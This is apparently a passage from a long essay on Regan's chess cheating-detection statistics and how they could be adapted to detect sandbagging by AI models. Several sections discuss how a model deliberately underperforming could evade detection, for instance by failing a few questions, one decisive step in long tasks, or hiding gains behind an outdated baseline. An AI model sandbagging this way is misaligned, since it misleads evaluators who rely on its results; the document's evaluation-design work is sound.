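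But the method can only correct for difficulty that shows up in the engine's values. In his 2026 slides, Regan reports on players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, under the title "Thinking Is Bad For You". Their IPR was 2860 ± 75 on moves that took them at most 30 seconds and 1410 ± 205 on moves that took 15 minutes or more, a gap of 1,450 points even after the correction for difficulty. This is probably because people move quickly when they see the answer and think for a long time when they don't, rather than because thinking makes them play worse.

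The same thing could happen to an AI model rated only on the questions where it reasoned longest. Raters should therefore choose the questions before seeing how the model handles them.

### The check on championship matches

Regan and Biswas tested the method on the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012. The 21,397 moves together gave an IPR of 2728, and the players' average rating, weighted by number of moves, was 2730. None of these matches was in the training data, which came from tournaments and mostly from weaker players. Some of their positions were in the fixed set, but this is not a problem, because the set supplies only positions and engine values, not the moves people chose.

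The agreement within two points is partly luck, since the 95% range was 2699 to 2756. Individual matches varied much more. The players' average rating fell outside the 95% range in two of the 17 matches, those of 1984 and 2012, and the IPR was higher both times. A larger sample in the *Compendium* shows a small bias the other way. For 74,280 moves from tournaments with an average rating between 2725 and 2750, the IPR was 2712 and the average rating was 2736, just above the IPR's 95% range. The method therefore estimates the average level of elite players to within about 25 points.

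### How far to trust one player's rating

The error bars come from the fitted agent. It chooses moves at random with known probabilities, so we can calculate the standard deviation of its average error over the player's own positions. Regan and Biswas assume that the error on the fixed set is uncertain by the same percentage and convert that to Elo. They also widen the bars by a factor of 1.4 to allow for plans that span several moves and for errors in the model.

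The error bars for a single player are wide. Karpov's 1,219 analysed moves in the 1984 match gave an IPR of 2809, with a 95% range of 2707 to 2912. Kramnik had only 274 analysed moves in the 2008 match, which gave an IPR of 2534 and a range of 2246 to 2821 that included his actual rating of 2772. Changes in the method can also move a rating based on so few moves. Anand's IPR for the 2008 match was 2723 in the *Compendium* and 2867 in the paper by Regan and Biswas a year later.

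The 2011 Canadian Open shows how this affects a whole field of players. The average IPR of the 31 players with Canadian ratings of 2400 or more was 2558, close to their average rating of 2516. But the standard deviation of their IPRs was 218 points, compared with 92 for their ratings. Regan, one of the 31, had a rating of 2422. His results in the event corresponded to a rating of 2268, and his 356 moves gave an IPR of 2525, with a range of 2242 to 2809.

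A few hundred decisions therefore determine a rating only to within 200 or 300 points either way. This is a serious limit for chess players, who can't produce more games on demand, but it matters less for AI models, which can answer thousands of questions.

### Karpov and Tal at Montreal

When Karpov and Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979, Karpov was rated 2705 and Tal 2615. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) gives Karpov an IPR of 2625 ± 155 and Tal an IPR of 2730 ± 185. Tal's IPR is higher, but the ranges overlap so much that the two players may well have performed equally.

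Their fitted parameters nevertheless make Karpov's agent better at avoiding scaled losses below about 0.42 (half a pawn from a level position) and Tal's better at avoiding larger ones. When the only alternative to the best move is about 5 centipawns worse, Karpov's agent chooses the alternative 27% of the time and Tal's 29%. When the alternative is two pawns worse, Karpov's agent chooses it 6.6% of the time and Tal's 5.6%. Averaging over the fixed set combines small and large losses, so two agents can differ in this way and still get the same rating.

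The rating also leaves out part of what made Tal dangerous. Regan and colleagues note that their model measures how players respond to the problems they face, not how hard they make the game for their opponents, which may put tactical players at a disadvantage.

Much of the difference between the two profiles may still be due to chance. Karpov's s and c are both lower than Tal's, and the ridges make such pairs hard to tell apart. Regan gives error bars for the ratings but none for s and c. A simple test would be to fit each player's odd-numbered and even-numbered games separately, since a real difference in style should appear in both halves. Interpreting an AI model's s and c beyond the rating they produce would require the same test on separate batches of questions.

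## Testing a performance against the rating a player should have

The IPR calculation estimates a rating from a player's moves. Regan and colleagues explain that the same model can also run in the opposite direction, and Regan uses it that way to test for cheating. He starts with the s and c for the player's official rating and projects how often someone at that level would match the engine, and how much they would lose per move, in the positions the player faced. Fitting s and c to the suspicious games themselves would leave no gap between projected and actual play to test.

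### From a rating to a z-score

A fixed limit, such as punishing anyone who matches the engine on 70% of moves, would fail because positions differ too much. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, reports that the two winners at Montreal in 1979 had the highest and lowest match rates in the tournament. Tal matched on 61.6% of his moves and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest by more than two points. The model projected 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov. Karpov had the higher rating, so his lower projection must come from his positions. Even for a fixed rating of 2700, the projections range from under 47% in games played by the engine Stockfish 4 to 64% in Regan's own games at one of the Lone Pine tournaments.

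If p_t is the probability that the fallible agent plays the engine's top move at decision t, the projected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. Each decision works like the toss of a biased coin, which gives

variance of the number of matches = Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

The standard deviation σ is the square root of this sum. The z-score is the observed number of matches minus the projected number, divided by σ. A positive score means the player did better than expected.

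The formula treats decisions as independent, but chess moves are not. Regan and Biswas therefore multiply σ by 1.15 for matches and by 1.4 for average error. Both factors come from trial runs on chess games, and the 1.4 goes back to early tests in which Regan found the calculated ranges up to about 30% too narrow. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers his z-scores by 10 to 15%, about the same as dividing them by 1.15. He set and checked that correction with millions of trials on resampled sets of 4, 9 and 16 games. An evaluator of AI models would have to repeat such trials, because questions that share a passage or a topic may depend on each other more or less than chess moves do.

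The same calculation works for a subject who does worse than expected. Suppose an AI model answers 1,000 questions, and at its expected level it has a 0.5 chance of picking the top-scored answer to each. It should then match about 500 times, with σ = √250 = 15.8, or 18.2 after widening. If it matches only 440 times, its z-score is −60/18.2, or about −3.3. A model performing at its expected level would score that low about once in 2,000 tries. Without the widening, the z-score would be −3.8 and the frequency about one in 13,500. The score shows only that the model did worse than expected, which need not be deliberate.

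The z-score also depends on how difficulty varies across the questions. If the model had a 0.9 chance on half of them and a 0.1 chance on the other half, the projection would still be 500, but σ would fall to 10.9 after widening, and 440 matches would give a z-score of −5.5. Two evaluators could therefore be right to draw very different conclusions from the same score on the same number of questions.

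For average error, each decision contributes the variance of its scaled loss:

v_t = Σ p_i δ_i² − (Σ p_i δ_i)², summed over the options at decision t

The variance of the average over T decisions is then (1/T²) Σ v_t. Regan and Biswas print 1/T in front of the sum, which must be a slip, because a factor of 1/T would make Karpov's range for the 1984 match about 3,600 rating points either way, and they report about 100.

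Average error can reveal much more than the match rate. Suppose a subject with an expected rating of 2700 faces the earlier three-move position 1,000 times and chooses like the 1600 agent. The subject matches 600 times against a projected 683, a z-score of −4.9. Its average error is 0.071 against a projected 0.035, a z-score below −13. The match rate misses most of this gap because it counts the bad third move the same as the harmless second one.

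In cheating cases, FIDE combines three z-scores into one. They cover matches, choices of any move tied for best, and average scaled loss.

### Screening and the full test

Regan's quick screening test combines engine matches and centipawn losses from turns 9 to 60 into a Raw Outlier Index. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) compares the scale to counting heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The expected score for a player of any given rating is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A score between 40 and 60 is normal. A score of 65 is a mild warning, and at 70 Regan may run the full test if the player is among the leaders. He avoids z-scores at this stage to remind arbiters that the index is not a basis for a verdict.

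The index compares a player with the average player of the same rating on an average mix of positions, so an unusual share of obvious moves can distort it. Regan supposes that about 20% of positions have a forced or obvious best move. A player rated about 2100 matches the engine on about 50 moves in 100. On that assumption, those are all 20 obvious moves and 30 of the other 80.

Suppose such a player makes 65 matches in 100 moves. Counting matches alone gives an index of 65, which is three standard deviations too high. But if 40 of the positions had an obvious move, the full test's projection rises to 40 plus 37.5% of the remaining 60, or 62.5 matches. With the widened σ of 4.3, the z-score is only 0.6.

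An AI model could come under suspicion for the opposite reason if an evaluation happened to contain few easy questions. Comparing the model's score with an average over other tests would be a screening test at best.

### What a high score is worth

Regan treats a z-score of 2.50 as the minimum for statistics to strongly support other evidence, and 5.00 as the level at which statistics might suffice alone. FIDE uses the same two figures for games played in person, but 4.25 instead of 5.00 for online chess. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022) already included these thresholds.

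A threshold of five standard deviations allows for how rare cheating is. An honest player reaches 4 only about once in 30,000 performances, but a tribunal needs the chance of honest play given the score, which also depends on how many players cheat. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online. At the lowest of these rates, 30,000 players might include three cheats and one honest player with a score of 4, so the odds of guilt are at most 3 to 1. The table gives the odds for other scores, assuming that every cheat reaches the score.

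| z-score | Frequency in honest play | Odds of cheating if 1 in 10,000 cheat | Odds of cheating if 1 in 50 cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 1 to 62 | 3 to 1 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 to 1 | 640 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires "comfortable satisfaction", which Regan takes to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence, or odds between about 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. For games played in person, only a z-score near 5 meets that standard.

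But not all cheats reach these scores. Regan argues that this makes no difference, because if only one cheat in ten scores 4 or more, the chance of an honest player doing so generally falls to a tenth as well. This is hard to reconcile with his own calibration. If honest players' scores follow the bell curve, one in 30,000 of them will exceed 4 however few cheats do. Online, that would leave 60 detected cheats for each honest player accused, instead of 600. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy, makes the same point without the arithmetic, saying that when most cheats take help sparingly, most players who score around the threshold may be innocent.

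There is no agreed figure for how common sandbagging is among AI models, so an evaluator should show how the conclusion changes with the assumed rate. If every sandbagger would score −3.3 or lower, the odds that a model with that score is sandbagging are about 230 to 1 when one model in ten sandbags, but only 2 to 1 when one in 1,000 does.

Extreme scores are also more likely to appear by chance as the number of tests grows. FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player performances a year, so about three honest players a year should get a z-score of 4 or more. In 2023 Regan's screening gave an index of 75, five standard deviations above the expected value, to a player rated in the 1400s who scored only 4 points out of 9. Large downward deviations happen by chance just as often. An evaluator who gives 100 models 20 tests each makes 2,000 comparisons, and should expect about one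 z-score of −3.3 or lower even if every model is honest.

Other evidence can make up for a lower score if it is independent of the moves and rare among honest players. Regan describes a player who had a z-score of 3.29, close to the score in the example above, and wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather. He estimates that at most ten players a year might do that, so an honest player should show both the score and the sweater only about once in 200 years. His improved model of August 2019 later gave the player scores above 5, and further games raised the total above 6.

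A rare detail such as green sneakers has nothing to do with cheating, and an investigator who looks for any oddity will always find one. When the second kind of evidence, such as the timing of a player's clicks online, has its own z-score, Regan adds the two scores and divides by √2. Two independent scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95. The formula doesn't apply to match rate and average error, which aren't independent because they come from the same moves.

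### How little help a cheat needs

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a cheat gains from a few assisted moves. He had Stockfish play itself with both sides set to a rating of 1500, and let a full-strength copy, rated 3190, choose a limited number of White's moves. He averaged each result over a million games.

Without help, White scored 0.515 points per game. One assisted move at a random moment made no difference, and five raised the score to 0.585. When the helper chose the moment by comparing the gain from helping now with the expected gain from waiting, one assisted move raised the score to 0.705 and two raised it to 0.822. By the Elo formula, these gains are worth about 140 and 255 rating points. People are worse than engines at converting an advantage into a win, so Keren estimates that a human would score about 0.63 with one assisted move, a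 gain worth about 85 points.

The z-score rises only slightly when a player gets help on one move per game. Nine games with 30 analysed moves each contain 270 decisions, and if each has a match probability of 0.5, the widened σ is 9.4. One assisted move per game adds at most nine matches, which raises the z-score by less than 1. Three per game raise it by up to 2.9, which roughly fits Regan's rule of thumb for what he can catch. The average-error test should respond more strongly if the help prevents blunders, but a player who needs help on only one move per game can probably stay below every threshold for a long time.

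On a multiple-choice test, a sandbagging model has no such advantage, because each question counts the same. If it deliberately fails 20 of 1,000 questions, its z-score falls by about 1, but its accuracy falls by only two percentage points. Long tasks are more like chess games. A model that writes a program over hundreds of steps can ruin the result with one bad decision, and a test on all its decisions would probably not detect it.

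### Where the expected rating comes from

All these calculations assume that the player's rating is right. During the pandemic, official ratings stayed frozen for years while many young players kept improving, so when honest juniors returned to tournaments, their play looked like cheating. In Regan's 2013 figures, the match rate rises by 1.5 percentage points per 100 rating points. A junior 300 points stronger than the frozen rating would therefore have a match rate 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, which over 1,000 moves gives a z-score of 2.5.

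In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) calls estimating these players' true strength his most important scientific task since the pandemic began. He used a rough formula for growth by age, which he says held up for two years with one small revision for preteens. In October 2022 he also scaled back its projections above 2000.

More data make this problem worse. The gap caused by a wrong expectation grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but σ grows only with its square root. Over 10,000 decisions, the same error of 4.5 points gives a z-score of 7.8. AI models can easily answer that many questions, so a model that isn't sandbagging could look almost certain to be doing so if its expected level is set slightly too high.

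The evaluator can fix this by including the uncertainty of the expectation in σ. If the expected match rate in the example of 440 matches is uncertain by 2 percentage points, or 20 matches, the combined σ is √(18.2² + 20²) = 27. The z-score then shrinks from −3.3 to −2.2. With that uncertainty, a shortfall of 6 points can never give a z-score below −3, however many questions the evaluator adds.

A new AI model has no rating earned independently of the evaluation, but its results on other tests could serve as a substitute. For exams, Regan and Biswas suggest replacing the chess rating with a student's past grades or test results, or even the overall score on the same exam. The overall score would not work against sandbagging, because a model that failed throughout the exam would also lower the performance expected of it. Results from other tests avoid this problem if the model had no reason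 to fail them. But the evaluator would first have to learn which values of s and c go with which results, by fitting the formula to many models that answered honestly. A model can also be strong in mathematics and weak in biology without hiding anything.

The expected rating could also come from earlier versions of the model. A new version that does clearly worse than its predecessor deserves a closer look, although retraining can damage one skill while improving others. The more serious problem, as with the juniors, is that the old rating is usually too low, because new versions are usually stronger. A model that has improved by 300 points and hides 300 points would get a z-score of zero.

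The evaluator could also give the same model the same questions under another condition, for example with different instructions or with no apparent consequences for a high score. This needs no rating, since the expected result in one condition comes from the answers in the other. The test is less precise because both sets of answers contain chance variation. With 500 matches in one condition and 440 in the other, σ for the difference is 25.7 after widening, and the z-score is −2.3 instead of −3.3. The comparison also fails if the model holds back in both conditions.

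Chess has the same weakness, since the test takes its expectation from a rating that a sandbagging player has already lowered.

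## What the engine supplies and how strong it must be

Every rating and z-score described so far depends on the engine's values, and no engine plays perfect chess. The method needs the engine to supply a complete list of options, a value for each on a stable scale, a ranking better than the player's own, and, in the newer version, values at successive search depths.

### The list of options

In its normal playing mode, an engine fully evaluates only the move it ranks best and drops the others once they prove worse. Regan's screening test uses this mode, which takes 10 to 15 minutes per game. For the full model, Regan and Haworth ran Rybka 3 in a slower mode that evaluates up to 50 moves equally thoroughly. They let it drop any move more than four pawns worse than the best, which saved a lot of time and avoided a known fault in Rybka's values beyond about five pawns. Very few positions had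 more than 50 moves left after this cutoff.

A missing option distorts the probabilities of all the others, because they must add up to 1. In the earlier three-move position, the 2700 agent plays the best move 68% of the time. If the engine left out the second move, the formula would raise that to 86% and give no probability for the missing move.

### How much stronger than the player

In their 2011 slides, Regan and Haworth say the engine can be imperfect but must be far enough above the players to count as an authority, which they put at 200 to 400 Elo points. They used Rybka 3. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design it, thought it would play at about 2750 when searching to depth 14, better in the early phases and worse in the endgame. From this they estimated a strength of 2650 to 2700 at depth 13, the depth their computers could manage. By their own rule, an engine of that strength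 can judge players up to somewhere between 2250 and 2500, but they used it for players up to 2700.

It worked better than the rule suggests. In the 2006–2009 games, the fitted s improved at every step from 2200 to 2700. Of the twelve levels, 2700 was the one where the projected shares of best, second-best and lower moves were closest to the actual shares.

The calibration explains much of this. The table records how much players rated 2700 lose by Rybka's evaluations, including on moves where the player was right and Rybka was wrong. A new player who loses the same amount gets the same rating. The engine's mistakes therefore have little effect on the ratings as long as they affect new players as much as they affected the players in the training games.

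An engine no stronger than the players should still have trouble separating the best of them, and the 1991–1994 games show a hint of this. When Regan and colleagues converted the freely fitted parameters to ratings, players rated 2700 came out at 2630 and players rated 2600 at 2639. The 9-point difference is well within the margin of error, so it may be chance.

Ratings far above the engine's own strength are harder to interpret. Regan's 2012 compendium gives Karpov and Kasparov a joint IPR of 3002 for games 10 to 29 of their 1984 match, about 300 points above the estimate for Rybka at the depth used. The figure means they lost very little according to Rybka's evaluations, but Rybka was too weak at that depth to identify play at a level of 3000. Regan now uses engine settings that play at about 3100 to 3200, which meets the 200-point requirement for any human player.

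A weaker engine is sometimes the right choice. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares people move by move with an engine of about their own strength, to study how they depart from a decision-maker with similar limits. When the player and the engine choose differently, such a comparison can't show which of them is right.

### Could Crafty rank the champions?

Guid and Bratko used Crafty, a program rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions it ranked. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* says that its ability to rank them is counterintuitive and needs justification. In 2008, Guid, Perez and Bratko tried to justify it by weakening Crafty further and repeating the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12 ply. They reasoned that if the ranking stayed the same as the program became stronger with depth, a still stronger program would probably not change it either.

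The ranking stayed the same for players whose scores differed clearly from the others'. José Raúl Capablanca had the best score at every depth, while Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz stayed near the bottom. In a test with 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca came first in 95% of all combinations of sample and depth. Guid and Bratko later ran three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, on positions from these three champions and on more than 20,000 positions from the others. Every program ranked Capablanca first at every depth, followed by the other champions as a group, then Euwe, then Steinitz.

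Players of similar strength changed places depending on the engine. Karpov ranked ahead of Kasparov with Crafty at all depths, but behind him with Rybka 3. Bobby Fischer did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. The average scores also depended on the program, and those from both versions of Rybka were far from those of Crafty and Shredder. Regan and Biswas point out that these results justify a ranking but not an absolute scale like Elo.

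A short calculation shows how a weak engine can rank stronger players. Suppose every position has two reasonable moves. The player finds the better one with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

match rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

The match rate rises with p whenever q is above one half. If q is 0.7, a player who is right 80% of the time matches the engine on 62% of moves, and one who is right 90% of the time matches on 66%. The match rates rank the two players correctly, even though both are better than the engine. But the gap between them has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4, so it takes more than ten times as many positions to establish it with the same confidence.

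The calculation fails if the engine and some of the players tend to make the same mistakes. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* warns that an engine trained on certain players' games may favour their style. Guid and Bratko accept that Capablanca's first place partly reflects his preference for simple positions. Agreement between programs can't rule this out, because positions that are easy for one program to judge are usually easy for the others.

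### The rating of a player who never errs

Regan also criticizes the Crafty studies for not estimating the level of play at which the engine stops being informative. His own work connects this question to a more popular one, the rating of perfect play. The IPR formula gives 3475 to an agent whose average error is zero, but an agent gets zero error by always choosing a move that Rybka 3 values most highly at depth 13. Rybka itself would get 3475 at that depth, although it plays at 2650 to 2700. A perfect player would sometimes choose moves that Rybka values less, and so would get a lower rating. The 3475 figure extrapolates the fitted line 775 points beyond the strongest players used to fit it.

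Regan and Biswas nevertheless find the number plausible as a limit for chess itself. If Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was then 2872, drew one game in 25 against a perfect player and lost the rest, his expected score would be 0.02 per game. The Elo formula would put the perfect player 676 points higher, at about 3550. This estimate depends heavily on the guessed draw rate, since one draw in 250 games would give about 3950.

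In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from his University at Buffalo seminar, Regan starts from a different guess, that the best current engines could plausibly score at least 25% against any opponent. If Stockfish 17 can, no player can be more than about 200 rating points stronger, so perfect play is in the 3800s at most. He suggests a range of 3500 to 4000.

Estimates from human games of the rating at which error reaches zero have varied considerably. In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), Regan used Stockfish 9 to analyze more than 10.6 million moves. A straight line through the average errors reached zero at a rating below 3300, although programs already had ratings above 3400. A quadratic curve raised the estimate to about 3500. A straight line fitted to data from games in the second half of 2024 gave 3193.

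A quadratic curve relating rating to match rate fitted players rated between 1000 and 2800 extremely well. Beyond that range, the curve peaked at a rating of 3000, with a match rate just under 75%, and then fell. Perfect agreement with the engine would have corresponded to a rating of about 1950, which Regan calls ludicrous. A reader objected that the bend was only an artifact of the quadratic and proposed an S-shaped curve. Regan agreed and has since switched his screening formula to a cubic with a similar shape.

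A limit near 75% has better evidence, because the top engines agree with each other on the best move only about that often, and different versions of one program agree no more often. A cheat who copies every move from one engine may therefore match another on only three moves in four, so testers who count matches can't expect a higher rate.

Regan concludes that his measurements are good up to about 3100 and mostly noise above that. Some of his own more striking figures exceed this limit. According to his 2025 slides, players rated 2000 to 2200 at the World Senior Team Championship had an IPR of 3235 on moves they made within ten seconds. They played these moves very accurately, but the figure is too high to place their play on the Elo scale.

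### Positions where the best move is known

Programmers have completely solved chess endgames with few pieces. They start from final positions such as checkmate and work backwards until they know the result of every position with best play by both sides. The resulting database, called a tablebase, gives each position a value of win, draw or loss.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases because a move that an engine ranks lower isn't necessarily a mistake. It may lead to the same result as the engine's choice. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They started with about 200 million games played by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million from international tournaments. They kept only positions with at most six pieces in which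 the player could still win or draw, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

For each position they calculated the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. β mattered more than skill in how often players blundered. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest players blundered less often at one level of β than the strongest did when β was 0.2 higher. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often when β was 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

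A simple formula fits these results quite well. If a player is k times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, then

blunder rate = β / (k − (k − 1)β)

The best value of k was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When 90% of the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 37.5% for the amateurs and 8.3% for the tournament players. When only 30% are blunders, the amateurs' rate falls to 2.8%, which is lower than the tournament players' rate in the harder positions. This confirms, without relying on any engine's judgment, that error rates are a poor guide to skill when the players faced different positions.

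Some positions occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different ratings on the same decision. Stronger players blundered less in most of the examples they show, but in several common positions they blundered more often than weaker players. Strategy can't explain this, because the player had a forced win and gained nothing by giving it up. So better players don't choose better in every position, even when the values are perfect, and a single question that strong subjects get wrong more often than weak ones may still have a correct key.

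Tablebase values are certain, but they don't show how bad a mistake is. Anderson and colleagues treat throwing away a win for a draw the same as turning it into a loss. In a drawn position, a tablebase gives the same value to a move that sets the opponent difficult problems and one that sets none. With only one size of error, nobody could fit s and c separately, just as with an ordinary answer key. Engine values are less certain, but they include the information about error size needed to fit both parameters.

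### What a pawn is worth

Those sizes are useful only if a pawn is worth the same throughout the data. The scaling integral corrects for how far ahead or behind a player is, but not for the player's strength, a problem Regan discusses in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018). Between two players rated 2000, the one who is a pawn ahead scores about 70%, as much as a player with a 150-point rating advantage. Stronger players win from a pawn ahead more reliably, and beginners less reliably.

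One remedy would be to convert each value to an expected score and measure the loss on that scale. But the conversion needs a curve, and the curve depends on a rating. Regan considered three choices:

- The engine's own rating, about 3200, would correct human perception with values that don't apply to humans.
- The player's rating would be circular when the purpose is to find it.
- A fixed rating such as 2000 would be arbitrary.

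When he first tried them, all three did worse than the scaling integral. By 2018 they had become competitive, but not enough to make him switch.

An engine's programmers can also stretch or compress the values it reports without changing its play, which depends only on how it ranks the moves. The makers of the engine Houdini advertised a calibration of its values that disagreed with Regan's data at every rating level. Different versions of a program can also disagree about a position. Guid and Bratko show a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca that ten program versions evaluated at 12 ply. The values range from +0.20 to −0.35, and two successive versions of Deep Shredder differ by 0.35.

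Search depth also changes the scale. In won positions, the engine's values tend to grow as it searches deeper, so the same mistake can register as a larger loss at a greater depth. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend a fixed depth and warn against comparing their scores directly with those from a much larger study by Charles Sullivan, which limited the engine by time. Engines at the same reported depth can also differ in strength. Regan found Rybka at a reported depth of 13 about as strong as some other engines at 17 to 20.

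Regan has found no general conversion between engines, so he refits the whole model for each major new release. Each set of training data takes about 250,000 processor-core hours to compute. He would like to pool several engines' values to make them more reliable, but the values have no common scale. The ratings are comparable across engines because he fits each version of the model to players with known Elo ratings. A reference model would also need an outside standard of this kind.

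### Tied moves

Rybka gave the top value to two or more moves in over 10% of positions, so people's preference for the first-listed move affects many decisions. Regan and Haworth originally corrected for this by deducting 0.03 pawns from each later tied move's value. In a level position with only two moves, both tied, this changes the 2700 agent's choices from 50–50 to about 60–40, and the 1600 agent's to about 58–42. Both splits are close to real players' preference.

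Three hundredths of a pawn can have this effect, even though no human could notice such a difference, because the exponent c is only about 0.5. Raising a small ratio to that power makes it much larger, so the first tiny loss changes the formula's output a lot, and further losses change it less. Small errors in the engine's values therefore matter most when the best moves are almost equal.

### Moves whose value changes with depth

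Regan and Haworth hoped to replace this correction with something less artificial, since the first-listed move often had a higher value at a lower depth. In 2011 they proposed using the values from every depth, weighted differently for each player. Stronger players would presumably give more weight to the values from greater depths.

Regan's attempts to fit a typical depth of thinking for each player failed. The fitting program found many local optima. The fitted depth drifted towards zero from many starting points, whatever the player's skill, perhaps because the noisy values at the lowest depths happened to match the moves.

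In *Depth of Satisficing*, Tamal Biswas argued that the position largely determines how deeply people look, because they stop when a move seems good enough. The engine Stockfish 6 gives Kramnik's losing capture against Anand in 2008 a positive value from depth 9 to depth 14 and finds the refutation only at depth 15, so Biswas treats 14 as the depth at which Kramnik was satisfied. He and Regan then averaged the values of players' mistakes and of the best moves at each depth, and found the depth at which the mistakes began to look worse. This depth, which measures skill from mistakes alone, increased steadily with rating over 1.08 million moves from 2010–2014, from near zero for novices to barely above 10 for the best players.

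The extension Regan announced in *Predicting Chess and Horses* in 2019 uses these changes in value, with new parameters set by hand rather than fitted. It produced the gains of about two percentage points for novices and four for elite players in positions with many reasonable choices. In 31.6% of the 49,793 elite positions of that kind, it predicted a different move from the engine's top move. Over all positions, the gains were smaller, at about one percentage point for the weakest players and just over two for masters.

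Even a gain of two percentage points is useful in a cheating test. All the gains come from predicting that the player will miss the engine's move, so a player who finds it anyway stands out more. The match rate in a typical test has a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points, and Regan estimates that the improvement can add 0.5 or more to a z-score.

The extra power makes the model less stable, because values at lower depths contain more noise. Regan reports that a short run of moves whose strength appears only in a deep search can now lead to a premature conclusion. In his trials, the model would have flagged a few games in which the players agreed to a draw after only well-known opening moves, though a real test removes such moves first. He believes that cheats will find it harder to fool the new version by deliberately playing a few bad moves, but he gives no figures.

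## Putting a reference model's scores in the engine's place

Regan and Biswas pointed out that exams and chess games present the same kind of problem. A rating program needs only the values of the options and the choices made, so it could grade a history exam as easily as a chess game.

In exam terms, the match rate is the score without partial credit, and the total error is the number of points lost with partial credit. Rasch models, a standard statistical tool for analysing tests, put each question's difficulty on the same scale as the test takers' ability and estimate both from the test takers' answers. Regan and Biswas instead infer difficulty from the engine's values for the moves. Their method would help with a new AI evaluation, which has no earlier test takers.

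For an AI subject, a reference model (another AI model that scores the possible answers) takes the engine's place. No published study appears to have fitted s and c to an AI model's answers, so the following procedure is a proposal modelled on the chess method:

1. Choose the questions before seeing any of the subject's answers, and leave out those it has probably memorised.
2. Fix the candidate set, the list of possible answers to each question.
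3. Have the reference model score every candidate, using the same instructions and settings throughout.
4. Subtract each score from the highest score for that question to get the losses.
5. Put each question to the subject in a fresh conversation and record which candidate it chooses.
6. Find the s and c that reproduce the subject's match rate and average error, then check whether they also predict how often it chooses the second-best and third-best answers.
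7. Calculate the average error that a fallible agent with this s and c would make on one fixed set of questions, the same for every subject.

Step 4 uses plain differences because an ordinary exam question has no equivalent of being two pawns ahead. Step 7 gives a number for ranking subjects, but converting it to a rating would require AI models of known ability, just as the chess method required players with known Elo ratings.

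### Language models playing chess

The easiest case is a language model that plays chess, because an engine can still supply the values. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had five models play 32 games each against engines of various strengths. They estimated ratings on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. They also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and 1,000 tactical puzzles, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% according to Stockfish.

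| Model | Rating from results | Moves without a mistake, ordinary positions (%) | Moves without a mistake, puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6 | 53.5 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 38.8 | 43.2 |

Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN connects a small language model to a chess network. C1-4B is an earlier small model trained for chess. Ranking the five models by their moves gives the same order as ranking them by their results, which is encouraging for a method based on moves. The moves also provide information that the results don't. C1-4B lost all 32 games, so its results show only that it was much weaker than its opponents. The gap between Gemini and Sol is small enough on all three measures to be due to chance.

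These ratings go out of date quickly. Less than a year earlier, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one model it tested, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, was better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611.

Estimating s and c requires the size of each loss, which a count of mistakes leaves out, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) converts engine values to winning chances, as Regan once tried, so a slip in a won position counts for little. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prefer centipawns because they still distinguish good moves from bad ones when one side is far ahead. An evaluator who measures answers by their chance of success faces the same choice, since that chance barely changes when it is near 0 or 100%.

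### Invalid answers and memorised questions

Language models sometimes make illegal moves, which aren't in the candidate set. Regan and Biswas pad short lists with phantom options of infinitely low value, but the formula gives these a probability of zero, so it can't account for a subject that chooses one. Pleiss and colleagues count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. They asked models for one move in each of 1,500 positions: 500 familiar ones that had occurred at least 1,000 times in master games, 500 reached by playing ten random moves for each side, and 500 made by placing pieces on the board at random.

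| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Measure | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss (centipawns) | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| | Illegal moves (%) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss (centipawns) | 35 | 434 | 830 |
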